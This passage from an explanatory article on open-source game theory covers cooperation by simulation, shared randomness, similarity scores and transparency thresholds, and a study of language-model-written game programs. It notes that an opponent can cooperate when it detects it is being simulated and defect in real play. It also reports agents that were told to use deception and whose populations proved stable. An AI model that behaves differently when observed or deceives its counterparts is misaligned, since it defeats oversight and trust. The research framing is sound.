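Occasional defection does not pay either. Suppose an opponent defects with probability q each time it runs. Each run draws fresh random numbers, so the program defects with probability 0.95q, and the opponent earns

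3 − 0.85q − 0.95q²

on average. This is less than 3 for every q above zero. The same calculation for other values of ε shows that defection never pays if ε is at most 1/3.

The running time depends on how the program runs its opponent. If the program used the interpreter described earlier, with a slowdown of 20, each level of simulation would run 20 times slower than the one above. The chance of reaching another level falls by only 5% each time, so the average running time would be infinite. To avoid this, the program has to execute the opponent's code directly. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* does this in Python, where each strategy calls the other as an ordinary function, but notes that runs can still be long.

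An opponent that can detect that it is being simulated can cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, so the two runs must match in everything the opponent can observe.

Players do not all have to use this program to cooperate. In the 2022 note on compatibility, Oesterheld showed that the program also cooperates with a FairBot that searches for proofs. Suppose there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then cooperates, so the simulation returns C and the simulating program cooperates in both of its branches. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

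### Three or more players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. If ε = 0.05, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and Cooper and colleagues show that the process usually never ends. The probability f that it does end satisfies

f = ε + (1 − ε)f²,

and the relevant solution is f = ε/(1 − ε), or about 5%.

The remedy is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε and calls this count T. If T is 0, it acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates all the players at earlier stages, giving them the list with entries removed from the front. Every simulation then has a smaller T, so the process always ends. The programs repeat many of the same simulations, which makes the average running time infinite for small ε. If they store and reuse the results, the average running time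 grows only as a power of 1/ε.

With shared random numbers, such programs can sustain any average payoffs that players could reach with a shared coin, provided each player gets more than their threat value. These payoffs include 1.5 each in the Battle of the Sexes, an outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less than text comparison. In one example from the paper, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Any two pirates can punish a defector by hiring lawyers, which leaves everyone with 9. Suppose pirate 1 uses a single random number to decide whether to defect, so that all the simulations of pirate 1 within a run agree. If pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, each of the others detects no defection in at least a quarter of their own runs.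 Their random numbers are independent of pirate 1's, so they often fail to punish the real defections. Pirate 1 averages more than 10.6 pieces, which makes full cooperation unstable. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that only run their opponents cannot fix this without shared random numbers. CliqueBots can, because their exact match detects any change of program.

### Acting on a similarity score

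An agent may be unable to read its opponent's source code and see only a number that measures how much the two programs differ. In one example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player submits a threshold. The difference score is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. A player cooperates if the score is no greater than their own threshold. With thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the players cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2 respectively.

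If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. A player who lowers theirs to 3/4 defects half the time, and the gap between the thresholds makes the other player defect a quarter of the time. The paper uses payoffs of G for mutual cooperation, G + 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The change raises the player's own average from G to 0.75G + 0.5 if G is below 2 and lowers it if G is above 2, so mutual cooperation is stable only if G is large enough. If G is 3 but the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 5 instead of 4, and each player's noise is independent, the change raises the average from 3 to 3.125, so mutual cooperation is not stable under this rule.

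A better choice of score can support cooperation where this one does not. The paper proves a folk theorem that, roughly speaking, recovers the cooperative outcomes available to players who see each other's full source code. But the score must respond to the changes that matter. If it reports the percentage of matching characters, rounded to a whole number, a player could reverse the last line of a 10,000-character program and still score 100%.

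Duclaux and colleagues prove this formally. If each player can change their program's action without changing the other program's input, the only stable outcomes without randomisation are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

A player can respond to an opponent without comparing the two of them. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a number θ. A player's probability of cooperating increases with their own θ plus γ times the other player's, where γ is fixed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who start near θ = 0 and adjust their numbers to raise their own payoffs move towards cooperation if γ exceeds 3/7. Full cooperation is still not an equilibrium at γ = 0.7, but it is at γ = 1.5. No player checks whether the two numbers match, so the result has little bearing on recognising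 copies.

### How much information cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information a program needs about its opponent before cooperation becomes stable. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Instead of the opponent's text, each program received a probability for each of the eight, with higher probabilities for those similar to the real opponent.

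The researchers measured similarity both by how often two programs act differently against the eight opponents and by how many edits it takes to turn one program's syntax tree into the other's. They defined transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, so a transparency of 0.5 leaves 1.5 bits.

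Each program also had a caution level. At a level of 0.8, it cooperated if there was at least an 80% probability that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Similarity of behaviour | Similarity of source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
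| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The researchers then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they kept cycling and about 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation.

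Programs that require certainty need full transparency, as CliqueBot does. Less cautious programs can cooperate with much less transparency, but they risk cooperating with a defector. The exact thresholds apply only to these eight programs and assume that DupocBot cannot find the short proofs of failed searches described earlier. If it can, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but each caution level no longer has a single threshold.

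### Programs written by language models

In 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied whether language models can judge and write programs for these games. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time on the original code and 84.2% after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names with random strings. It was therefore judging mainly by what the code does. Newer models are much stronger, but their judgements still don't provide the guarantee that a proof does.

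In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for two games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, repeated for ten rounds. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. Taking a coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively and some to use deception if it helped. Each agent wrote ten versions of its program. From the second version on, it saw the opponent's previous version before writing its own. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times.

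Each program received both players' source code, so it could have tested for an exact match without a quine. The study measured how much the opponent's code influenced a program's decisions, not whether the program checked for an exact match. That influence was greatest in the first version and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards short programs resembling tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's moves. The agents still read their opponents' code between games, and only 9.9% of later strategies showed no clear reaction to it.

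All three types of agent scored highest against the cooperative type. When the researchers used the scores to simulate evolution, the plain score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked directly for programs that cooperate with similar ones. It wrote the programs in each pair independently, and they compared source code using tools such as keyword searches. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Separately written CliqueBots would cooperate far less often, but this result does not show that the text comparison worked. The instructions also suggested starting with cooperation and falling back on tit for tat when the comparison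 was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate in every round without reading any code.

### Choosing a test

| Situation | Suitable test | What a positive result establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players can agree on one file | Exact match | The texts are identical | One extra space breaks it |
| Copies differ in comments, spacing or variable names | Normalised text | The programs are equivalent, if every rule preserves behaviour | Deeper rewrites fail |
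| Different authors write short programs, and time is plentiful | Proof search | The opponent cooperates | The search can take exponential time |
| The opponent is hard to analyse but quick to run | Simulation with random stopping | The opponent cooperated in one run | An opponent that detects the simulation can exploit it |
| Three or more players can run each other's programs | Simulation with shared random numbers | The others cooperated at earlier stages of the simulation | It needs a shared source of randomness and stored results |
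| The opponent's text is unavailable | Similarity score or probabilities | The opponent is probably similar | Small changes may escape the measure |
| A predictor runs a rewritten version of the agent | Proof that both programs give the same answer | The forecast equals the agent's choice | The proof may be too long to find |
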